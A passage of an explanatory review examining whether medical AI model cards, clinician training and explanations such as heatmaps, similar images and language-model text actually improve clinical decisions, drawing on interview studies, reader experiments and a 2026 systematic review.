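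These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals have to rely on the instructions that medical device law requires. These cover a device's purpose, performance and warnings, but the requirements were not written with AI in mind.

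## Does model documentation change clinical decisions?

The US government dropped its model card requirement partly because, it claimed, clinicians seldom opened the cards. A card can change a decision only if a clinician finds, reads and understands it, then remembers it at the right moment and applies it to her patient.

The invented card for the lung nodule system includes a warning that nobody has tested the system on people with previous lung surgery. A clinician may never learn that the card exists, may read it and forget the warning months later, or may remember the warning but overlook an old operation in her patient's record. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, the warning would influence only about a third of the decisions it should (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

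### Finding and reading the card

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians all worked in academic hospitals or a specialised institute and had already come across AI tools at work. The experts had developed AI for health care or helped introduce it.

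Many of the clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model, and they expected doctors to skip or forget disclaimers. They wanted the information inside the software, with a short summary first and more detail on request. Mingels invited 26 clinicians, and eight of the 18 who did not take part said they lacked time, so clinicians outside the study may be even less likely than the participants to read a model card.

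Some of the AI experts proposed safeguards that depend less on reading. The software could refuse to make predictions for patients outside the model's scope, or show a pop-up warning. The clinicians disagreed about both ideas. One argued that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, so a clinician should judge whether a model suits a patient. Others worried that doctors would tire of pop-ups and ignore them.

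Software that blocks the model's use outside the limits on its card would work even if nobody had read the card, but only for limits the software can check. It could easily enforce a minimum age, but it might miss lung surgery recorded only in an old letter.

### What the interviewees asked for

Most interviewees wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, which patients the developers had excluded and how many remained. One clinician wondered whether a model trained only on N1 cancers would suit a patient with N2 cancer, which has spread more extensively to the lymph nodes.

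Mingels gives a real example of such a mismatch. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. When it was used for decisions about primary therapy, the treatment recommendations were inadequate. A clear statement of intended use is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

The clinicians also wanted to know the size of the training data, because they associated more data with better performance. But a large dataset can be falsely reassuring. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk could have learned the same misleading pattern from far more patients.

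Several interviewees wanted more information about performance than the AUC. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still a poor choice if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question. Interviewees suggested reporting false positives and false negatives, which are more familiar to doctors. Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. A model card can help with this, but the answer depends partly on the decision, since a biopsy needs stronger evidence than a repeat scan.

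Many of the AI experts said developers often write the sections on limitations too vaguely. They added that developers can't identify all the likely misuses without help from clinicians.

Each interviewee then saw the same model described in three formats.

| Format | Intended readers | Interviewees' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Model Card | AI developers | The least popular of the three |
| Model Facts | Clinicians | The first page was the most popular, but the label lacked the size of the training data, the inclusion and exclusion criteria, and the balance between patient groups |
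| TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models | Readers of journal articles | Familiar layout and more about the training data, but partly too technical |

None of the formats was sufficient on its own, and the interviewees recommended combining them. Their preferences may partly reflect the presentation, because everyone saw the formats in the same order and the researchers deliberately used bullet points in one, prose in another and a table in the third. The interviewees made no decisions about patients, so the study can guide the design of a card but cannot show whether the card works.

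### Understanding the error rates

Even a card designed for clinicians can be hard to understand. Mingels cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its table of performance figures.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested whether radiologists could use the kind of figures a model card contains. Twenty-eight radiologists saw the prevalence of breast cancer and the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of a hypothetical computer-aided detection (CAD) system. They then estimated the probability of cancer after learning whether the system had called a mammogram positive or negative, without seeing the mammogram themselves.

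The radiologists' estimates of the probability of cancer were on average 30 percentage points too high. For example, if the prevalence is 0.5%, the sensitivity 95% and the false-alarm rate 5%, the probability of cancer after a positive result is about 9%. A radiologist who made the average error would put it at about 39%. The radiologists overestimated the probability even in trials where it was zero because a system with 100% sensitivity had classified the mammogram as negative. The prevalence had no significant effect on their estimates, even though the screen also showed it as a count, such as 5 in 1,000.

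This experiment is indirect evidence about model cards. Radiologists normally have the image in front of them and don't have to state a probability. Some of the hypothetical systems also raised false alarms for 95% of healthy women, which would make them useless in practice. But the experiment is a good reason not to expect clinicians to combine sensitivity, specificity and prevalence in their heads.

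A card could do the calculation for them. The false discovery rate is the share of positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same share for negative results. Like the PPV, both depend on prevalence. *Making AI severity scores more reliable in radiology* proposes showing both rates beside the AI's score, using local data. A study still has to test whether this helps radiologists.

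People who judged a hypothetical lawsuit seemed to respond to these rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports on an experiment in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% of participants who weren't told its false discovery rate sided with the plaintiff, compared with 48.8% of those who were. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% of participants who weren't told its false omission rate sided with the plaintiff, compared with 34% of those who learned it was 1%. Participants already knew the outcome when they assigned blame, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing the rates improves diagnosis.

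### Applying the information to a patient

One search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that gave a model card or facts label to some clinicians but not others and then measured their accuracy, reliance or choice of product. Such experiments may exist, because the search did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, or look specifically for studies of hospital purchasing or lay readers. However, Mingels also describes the Model Facts concept as "not thoroughly tested yet".

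*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment that the search found. Thirty-two physicians chose between two treatments, called "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first chose after seeing the results of a simulated clinical trial, in which patients on red did better. They chose again after seeing a simulated AI model's predictions for the individual patient, and a third time after learning whether the model's training data included similar patients and how well it had performed in external validation. A model card would contain much of the information in this last step, but the survey presented it as plain text.

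Physicians generally became more confident in their choices when they learned that the training data included similar patients, and less confident when they learned that it did not. This information affected the choices themselves less consistently. For one patient, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When they learned that the training data included no similar patients, only three changed their choice.

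For another patient whom the training data did not represent, nine physicians changed their choice at the same stage. For this patient, the model predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects with blue. A warning may influence physicians more when the decision is already close. This explanation is tentative because the change was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

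The physicians who stayed with blue were not necessarily wrong. The first patient was too frail for the clinical trial, so neither the trial nor the model was a good guide. Because the study had no correct answers, it can show whether information changes decisions but not whether it improves them.

The physicians also learned about the gap in the training data at the same time as the model's validation results, so good results may have reassured them. In a later interview, one participant described the warning as "a disclaimer and not a big deal" because the model had performed well. The same person gained confidence from the honesty of the disclosure. A frank card could therefore increase clinicians' trust in a model even for the patients it warns about.

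In these interviews, six physicians thought aloud about the first patient. When told about the gap, they tended to favour the treatment that the trial supported. Hussain and colleagues suspect that a researcher's presence influenced them. If so, physicians may be able to apply such a warning when someone prompts them to think about it, but often fail to do so alone.

For three of the patients, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a matched group of patients outside the trial. Twenty of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this procedure afterwards. The question covered only this one unfamiliar method, although the paper's abstract presents the result as a failure to understand validation in general. Physicians might still respond correctly to a failed validation without being able to explain the method, just as they can use a blood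 test sensibly without knowing the chemistry.

The experiment tested model information under fairly favourable conditions, because the physicians didn't have to find the information or remember it from weeks earlier. But they always saw the model's prediction first, and might have resisted it more if they had known the model's limits beforehand. Hussain and colleagues suggest making clinicians review a model's quality before they see its prediction. A future experiment could test this by randomly varying the order.

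A model card would sometimes need to make clinicians rely on AI more. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated the predictions as independent of their own information. As a result, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

Radiologists might give a good AI more weight if they saw clear performance figures. Their assumption that the AI's errors are independent of their own is harder to correct. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same blurred X-ray can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. A model card could help with this only if it reported how often the AI is wrong in the cases that radiologists also get wrong.

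A randomised trial of a card should test clinicians some weeks after they receive it, so that the results reflect what they remember. If the card's warning applied to patients who had had lung surgery, and one patient in 20 had, a set of 100 ordinary cases would include only about five of them. Researchers would need to add more such cases and report their results separately. They should also check whether the card makes clinicians reject good advice about other patients.

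### Training before the first case

Hospitals could also teach clinicians about an AI system before they use it. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. According to Hussain and colleagues' summary, before the pathologists considered individual predictions, they wanted to know what was in the training data, what limitations the system had and what its designers had aimed for. The Dutch clinicians asked for some of the same information five years later.

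*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes training materials for users of a medical AI assistant and reports that the materials affected the strategies of pathologists who used the assistant in a study. This finding is more informative than an interview about preferences, but the change in strategy may not have improved diagnosis.

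*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes a more active form of training. The trainee makes predictions for cases chosen to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses. After each one, she learns how she and the AI performed and sees the features of similar cases. She then writes down a rule for when to trust the AI. For example, a radiologist who sees the lung nodule system miss several tiny cancers might write "Check very small nodules myself." Because she has practised applying the lesson, she may remember it better than a line on a card.

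Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, also use examples to prepare people for working with an AI. They developed interactive examples because earlier studies of explanations had found that people relied too much on wrong AI outputs. The examples are meant to teach health professionals when to rely on the system before they use it to make decisions. Researchers could test whether the interaction is worth the extra time by comparing it with a written card that covers the same strengths and weaknesses.

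Some of Mingels's interviewees also favoured e-learning and practice sessions. One clinician thought a presentation would be more memorable if doctors could use the model the same day. However, Hussain and colleagues cite research showing that training does not reliably eliminate automation bias.

Training can also make clinicians too sceptical. If half of the practice cases show the AI failing, trainees may expect it to fail as often with patients. Trainers would need to explain that they selected the cases and say how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use. Hospitals would also have to train new staff and update the lessons when a new version of the AI behaves differently.

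### Documentation for hospital committees

A model card can affect patients even if no clinician reads it, because a purchasing committee may use it to choose a better system. Suppose 2,000 of the people a hospital examines for lung nodules each year have cancer. A system with 90% sensitivity misses 200 of the cancers and one with 85% misses 300. Choosing the better system prevents the AI from missing 100 cancers a year, although radiologists would have caught some of them. A reader study would not detect this benefit if all its participants used the same system.

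Committee members also have an easier task than a doctor with a patient waiting, because they can set aside time to read the card, ask a statistician about the figures and question the vendor. But the card may make little difference if the vendor exaggerates, or if the hospital's existing software supplier offers only one suitable tool.

There is little evidence that cards influence such choices. In the closest experiment, *What's documented in AI?* found the moderate effect on downloads mentioned earlier, but it did not study hospital buyers. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular AI models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged about 600 words. The researchers warn that a holiday period may have hidden some of the effect and recommend larger studies.

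Nabla's *Beyond the Model Card* (2026) is more directly about hospitals, but it is a vendor's blog post. It summarises a conversation between Nabla's head of information security and Brenton Hill, head of operations and general counsel at CHAI, which publishes its own model card. They call model cards an important foundation but advise hospitals to ask better questions rather than just collect more information. Both speakers have an interest in the subject, and the post doesn't establish whether model cards have changed what hospitals buy.

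Researchers could test this by having hospital committees make a simulated purchase. Each committee would compare the same two systems, one of which has higher overall accuracy but was never tested on patients like the hospital's own. Half of the committees, chosen at random, would receive model cards as well as the usual sales material. The researchers would record which system each committee chose and whether it asked for a local test first.

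Real purchases will also provide some evidence after the US disclosure duty ends in December 2026. Some hospitals will probably still require the information in their contracts, and researchers could compare what those hospitals buy with what others buy. But hospitals that require documentation may also be more careful in other ways, so a difference in purchases would not prove that the documentation caused it.

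## Do explanations improve on the AI's bare answer?

Clinicians read a model card, if at all, before they start using an AI system. Similar cases, counterfactuals and heatmaps appear during the decision, usually beside the AI's prediction, and take up time with every patient. They are worth that time only if clinicians decide better with them than with the prediction alone. Haag's pooled estimate of the added benefit of explanations, across many fields, was just 0.09 standard deviations. Two large experiments on skin disease have compared retrieved images with predictions alone, and smaller trials have tested heatmaps.

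### Probabilities or pictures

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. Just over half of the participants were board-certified dermatologists, a quarter were dermatology residents and about an eighth were general practitioners. They saw the images in batches of 28, with four images for each diagnosis, and diagnosed every image first without help and then with one of four kinds of support.

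| Support | What participants saw | Effect on accuracy | Mean time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's class probabilities | A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 s |
| AI's malignancy probability | One percentage | No improvement | 5.2 s |
| Retrieved images | The four closest stored images for each of the seven diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 s |
| Crowd's class probabilities | How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 s |

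Participants took 5.6 seconds per image without support. The second look at each image can't explain the 13-point gain from class probabilities, because they also got one with the two kinds of support that didn't help.

The malignancy probability was also a bare answer. It could help someone decide whether to take a biopsy, but not choose between three kinds of cancer. The class probabilities addressed the task directly, and with them participants became about as accurate as the AI, which on its own identified an average of 77.7% of the lesions in each category.

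The retrieved images did not reveal the AI's answer. Every diagnosis had four images, however unlikely the AI considered it, so counting labels did not help. Participants had to compare the lesion with up to 28 small pictures, on an interface designed mainly for phones and tablets. They enlarged few of the pictures, and fewer as the test went on. The experiment is good evidence against replacing a reliable answer with this display, but it did not test what a few similar cases would add to the answer. Tschandl and colleagues note that another form of retrieval might still help.

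The setting was also unfavourable to retrieval. Most participants knew these lesions and could name one in a few seconds, so a search that took three times as long was a nuisance. In the orbital study, where retrieval improved accuracy, most radiologists had little experience with the scans and took over four minutes per case anyway.

Class probabilities helped experienced participants less than inexperienced ones. Experts gained 13.4 points on images where they hesitated but nothing where they were confident (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. They suggest that experts who feel sure of a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not consult it.

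Another test, with 155 participants, included deliberately faulty advice. The researchers took images that the AI had classified correctly and reordered its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with normal advice and fell by a median of 6.3 points with faulty advice. Even the most experienced group was susceptible. The researchers did not repeat this test with retrieved images, so it is unknown whether those pictures of real lesions would have helped participants notice the fault.

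### One prediction in four formats

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed every participant an AI prediction and varied what came with it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that *Nature Medicine* has since published the study, but the figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats: the bare answer with the model's confidence, a heatmap, three similar images that all had the diagnosis the AI had predicted, or a short text from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers told GPT-4V what the AI had diagnosed and asked it for the reasons, so the text always supported the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

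In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it.

| Format | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
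| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a format helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong. This would happen if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when to. People still gained overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If they reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than 60% of the time, every format would leave them worse off than having no AI.

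Only the text explanation differed clearly from the bare answer, widening the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Similar images widened the gap by 4.7 points, which is compatible with no effect (−5.5 to 15.0). The overall gain with similar images was 1.5 points larger than with the bare answer, also not a significant difference (p = 0.385).

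Most of the overall improvement with AI came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, meaning fewer false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, people who read poor-quality text improved by about 9 points more than people who saw poor-quality similar images. Xu and colleagues conclude that laypeople find it hard to tell whether such text is reliable. They suspect that a fluent story is easier to accept than a set of pictures, which people have to compare.

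They therefore suggest that tools for the public could favour similar images, which encourage active comparison. Their results give this only limited support, because similar images misled people less than the text did but slightly more than the bare answer.

### Two opposite ways to choose the cases

The choice of images probably affected this result. Participants saw only images with the label the AI had predicted, so when it mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, they saw three images of melanomas.

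The 2020 experiment had the opposite problem, because it showed every diagnosis equally often. For the 61-year-old's lung nodule, its method would show equal numbers of cancers, scars and benign growths.

In the experiments by Xu and by Solomon and colleagues, the similar cases could only agree with the AI. Neither experiment tested an unrestricted search, which would retrieve the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis. Such a search might help less when the AI is right, because some of the cases would contradict it, and might do less harm when the AI is wrong.

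### Physicians and wrong advice

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. Each looked at 12 photographs and typed three possible diagnoses, with no patient history or examination. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time.

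| Format | Gain in correct first diagnoses (95% confidence interval) | Gain in lists that included the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 25.8 points (16.8 to 34.9) | 45.0 points |
| Heatmap | 21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | 43.8 |
| Language-model text | 17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | 36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. In the preprint, this holds for first diagnoses, but the heatmap did best when the researchers counted all three diagnoses, and the differences between formats were not significant. The gain in first diagnoses was 4.9 points smaller with similar images than with the bare answer, with a confidence interval from 18.2 points smaller to 8.4 points larger (p = 0.472). The researchers would have needed roughly 20 times as many physicians to narrow that interval to about three points either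 way. The experiment can't rank the formats for physicians, though it gives no sign that any explanation improved on the bare answer by much.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points in any format. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted bad advice. But the physicians, like the doctors in Solomon's experiment, were so often wrong without the AI that bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

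Any harm to the physicians' accuracy would be hard to see, as a rough calculation shows. With the bare answer, wrong advice lowered laypeople's accuracy by about a fifth of its initial level. The same proportional drop among physicians would be only 2.4 percentage points. It could be measured only in those who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. They were about half of the physicians, or roughly 20 per format, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, so a 2.4-point drop would be about one answer per format.

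The physicians appeared to resist the AI's wrong advice, but they also ignored a lot of its good advice. Anyone who copied the AI's prediction would have been right about 79% of the time. With the AI's help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and included it somewhere in their list in about 60%. They often seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own, which may be sensible caution. An explanation that helped physicians recognise when the AI was right could have raised their accuracy a great deal, but none of the three explanations clearly did so.

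### A doubtful measure of deference

To check whether expertise protected the physicians, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

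Because the task is so difficult, this measure doesn't reliably distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time would get two images in a row wrong 78% of the time. If the AI had also misread those two images, the researchers would label her deferential. Physicians who know more about skin disease will get the label less often, whether or not they resist the AI.

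The measure works better for laypeople, who were right about 70% of the time without help. Even so, people who are good at recognising melanomas are more likely to get at least one of the two critical images right, which partly explains why deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, and the least experienced participants in the 2020 experiment also changed their diagnoses most often, but this comparison of laypeople's accuracy exaggerates the evidence for it.

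The language-model text may also have made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With it, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI). A physician whose confidence is a reliable guide can refer the right patients to a specialist, even if her own diagnoses are no better. When the AI was wrong, however, the text made laypeople's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

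Both experiments took place in 2024 and used one text per image. The researchers prompted GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have made it sound more confident. Text from a newer model, or from one allowed to disagree with the diagnosis, could affect people differently.

### Does deciding first help?

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some participants gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the researchers hid the AI's answer.

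The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. For laypeople, the estimated difference was 0.5 points, and the confidence interval excludes differences larger than about 2.6 points in either direction. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2.0 points, with a much wider interval (−9.1 to 5.0).

The abstract makes the stronger claim that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The main text supports this mostly with the share of deferential participants. Among laypeople, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but this was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that read the language-model text. With about 20 physicians in each combination of format and order, that is a difference of about four people, and the measure works poorly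 for physicians.

The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first does little harm to overall accuracy. They are weaker evidence for adopting the practice, although the researchers call them clear evidence for it. Committing first may still protect people from wrong advice, and it lets the software detect when a clinician disagrees with the AI. The researchers suggest giving a brief reason in routine cases and showing similar cases or conflicting features only after a disagreement. This would save time, but they did not test it.

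### What heatmaps add

Most research on explanations in medical imaging concerns heatmaps and related methods. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found such methods in 37 of the 51 studies they reviewed. The better experiments in the review give little reason to expect that adding an explanation to the AI's answer makes clinicians' decisions more accurate.

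In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added. The last increase, 0.8 points, was not significant, and practice could have contributed to it because the heatmap always came last. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the heatmap, 31% were changes for the worse.

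More detailed explanations can even reduce accuracy. In another experiment, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system's breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest display, and found them harder to understand. Their trust in the AI did not change. In a third experiment, 16 orthopaedic doctors did no better with colour-coded heatmaps than with the AI's prediction alone.

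Heatmaps do not seem to protect clinicians from wrong advice either. In a study of 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so Ud Din and colleagues discuss the study but exclude it from their counts. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

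Two studies, with nine and four clinicians, did report better diagnoses with this kind of explanation, but both were before-and-after comparisons with a high risk of bias. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) reports the benefits named in its title, but Xu and colleagues cite it as an earlier case in which final accuracy did not differ significantly between types of support.

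The effect may be small partly because a heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the AI's prediction but not how the AI interpreted that part. If the AI mistakes a scar for a cancer, the heatmap will often mark the scar, which is where a radiologist would expect the mark to be. A heatmap can expose a mistake when it marks something irrelevant, such as a label on the film, but many wrong predictions are based on the relevant part of the image.

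Concept-based explanations may avoid this problem because they describe a prediction through features that clinicians already use, such as anatomical landmarks or diagnostic criteria. The review compares studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmap-type explanations poorly because the explanations marked the wrong places, and a related study found no improvement in detecting lesions. In another, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. The studies are small and differ in more than the type of explanation, so the comparison justifies a direct trial but doesn't establish which type works better.

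### A heatmap as a lesson

Heatmaps can also help people who never see them while caring for patients. In the 2020 skin lesion study, Tschandl and colleagues examined the heatmaps for all their training images. When the AI predicted a pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage, the heatmaps highlighted the skin around the lesion unusually strongly. The researchers realised that this skin is always sun-damaged, and that people who concentrate on the lesion may overlook this clue.

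They then taught medical students to look for sun damage in the background. Among 189 students, correct diagnoses of these growths rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and accuracy across all seven diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Six of the 25 test images showed this type of growth, so the improvement on those six accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. The students evidently did not make many new errors on the other lesions.

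No comparison group received a different lesson, so some of the improvement could come from taking the test again. But this use of explanations has a clear advantage over showing a heatmap on every scan. Experts have time to check whether a pattern makes medical sense, and clinicians can then apply it without the AI and without spending extra time.

### What the 2026 review counted

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies of medical imaging published up to November 2025. For each outcome measured directly, they counted the studies that reported a positive result.

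| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Perceived usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The 23 positive results for decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they look, because the review accepted studies that compared explained AI with no AI, as well as studies that compared it with AI that gave no explanation. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeons' result as positive, although nearly all of their improvement came before they saw the heatmap.

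Another positive result comes from Cabitza and colleagues' fracture study, in which similar cases replaced the AI's prediction. The gain in accuracy was small and not significant, although the review reports it as significant.

Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk, which adds up to 52 rather than 51. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. This rule is strict, but one or two unusual clinicians can determine the result of a study that small.

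The review finds example-based explanations more promising than heatmaps, but this finding is not specific to similar cases because the category is much broader. The review lists counterfactuals, prototypes and influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples that affected it most. It does not list image retrieval, although its text discusses the fracture study as an example of similar cases.

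The evidence for the whole category is also weaker than the review suggests. The 118 participants in the category's strongest study, *GANterfactual*, were not experts. The review acknowledges this elsewhere but still includes them in its total of 861 clinicians. Another study in the category, which tested Cabitza's "judicial" design, used two opposing heatmaps and no similar cases.

The safety results point to a different conclusion. None of the four studies that gave clinicians a single AI recommendation found that an explanation clearly made them safer. Two had negative results, one found no effect and one was mixed. The two positive studies, the fracture study and the judicial one, did not give clinicians a single recommendation to follow. Four studies are too few to rule out a safety benefit, and 40 of the 51 studies did not address safety at all.

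### Popular explanations and better decisions

Clinicians often like explanations that don't improve their decisions. The review's table suggests this, since perceived usefulness has the highest share of positive results and safety the lowest. In one study, ten clinicians compared several explanations of a model that predicted whether a patient would need hospital care, and they preferred SHAP's feature contributions in 58% of cases. According to the review, they also complied with the AI 86% of the time, even when its classifications were deliberately wrong.

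Similar cases had this kind of success with the residents in the fracture study, and counterfactuals had it with the two radiologists who watched X-ray videos. A developer who asked these clinicians what to build would have got a reasonable guide to what they would enjoy using.

People's reports of their own understanding have a similar weakness. In one study described in the review, 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of AI output and often understood them less well than they thought. A question with a right answer, such as which of two patients the model rated at higher risk, could have revealed this, but asking whether an explanation was clear would have missed it.

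Preference still affects whether people use an aid. The participants in the 2020 experiment, for example, soon stopped enlarging the retrieved images. Dislike can therefore be a good reason to redesign a display. But before a hospital adopts a popular display, it could test it on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, giving some of its clinicians the display and others only the AI's answer. The cases should include some that the AI actually got wrong but that clinicians can usually diagnose without help, so that the hospital can see whether wrong advice leads clinicians to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid.
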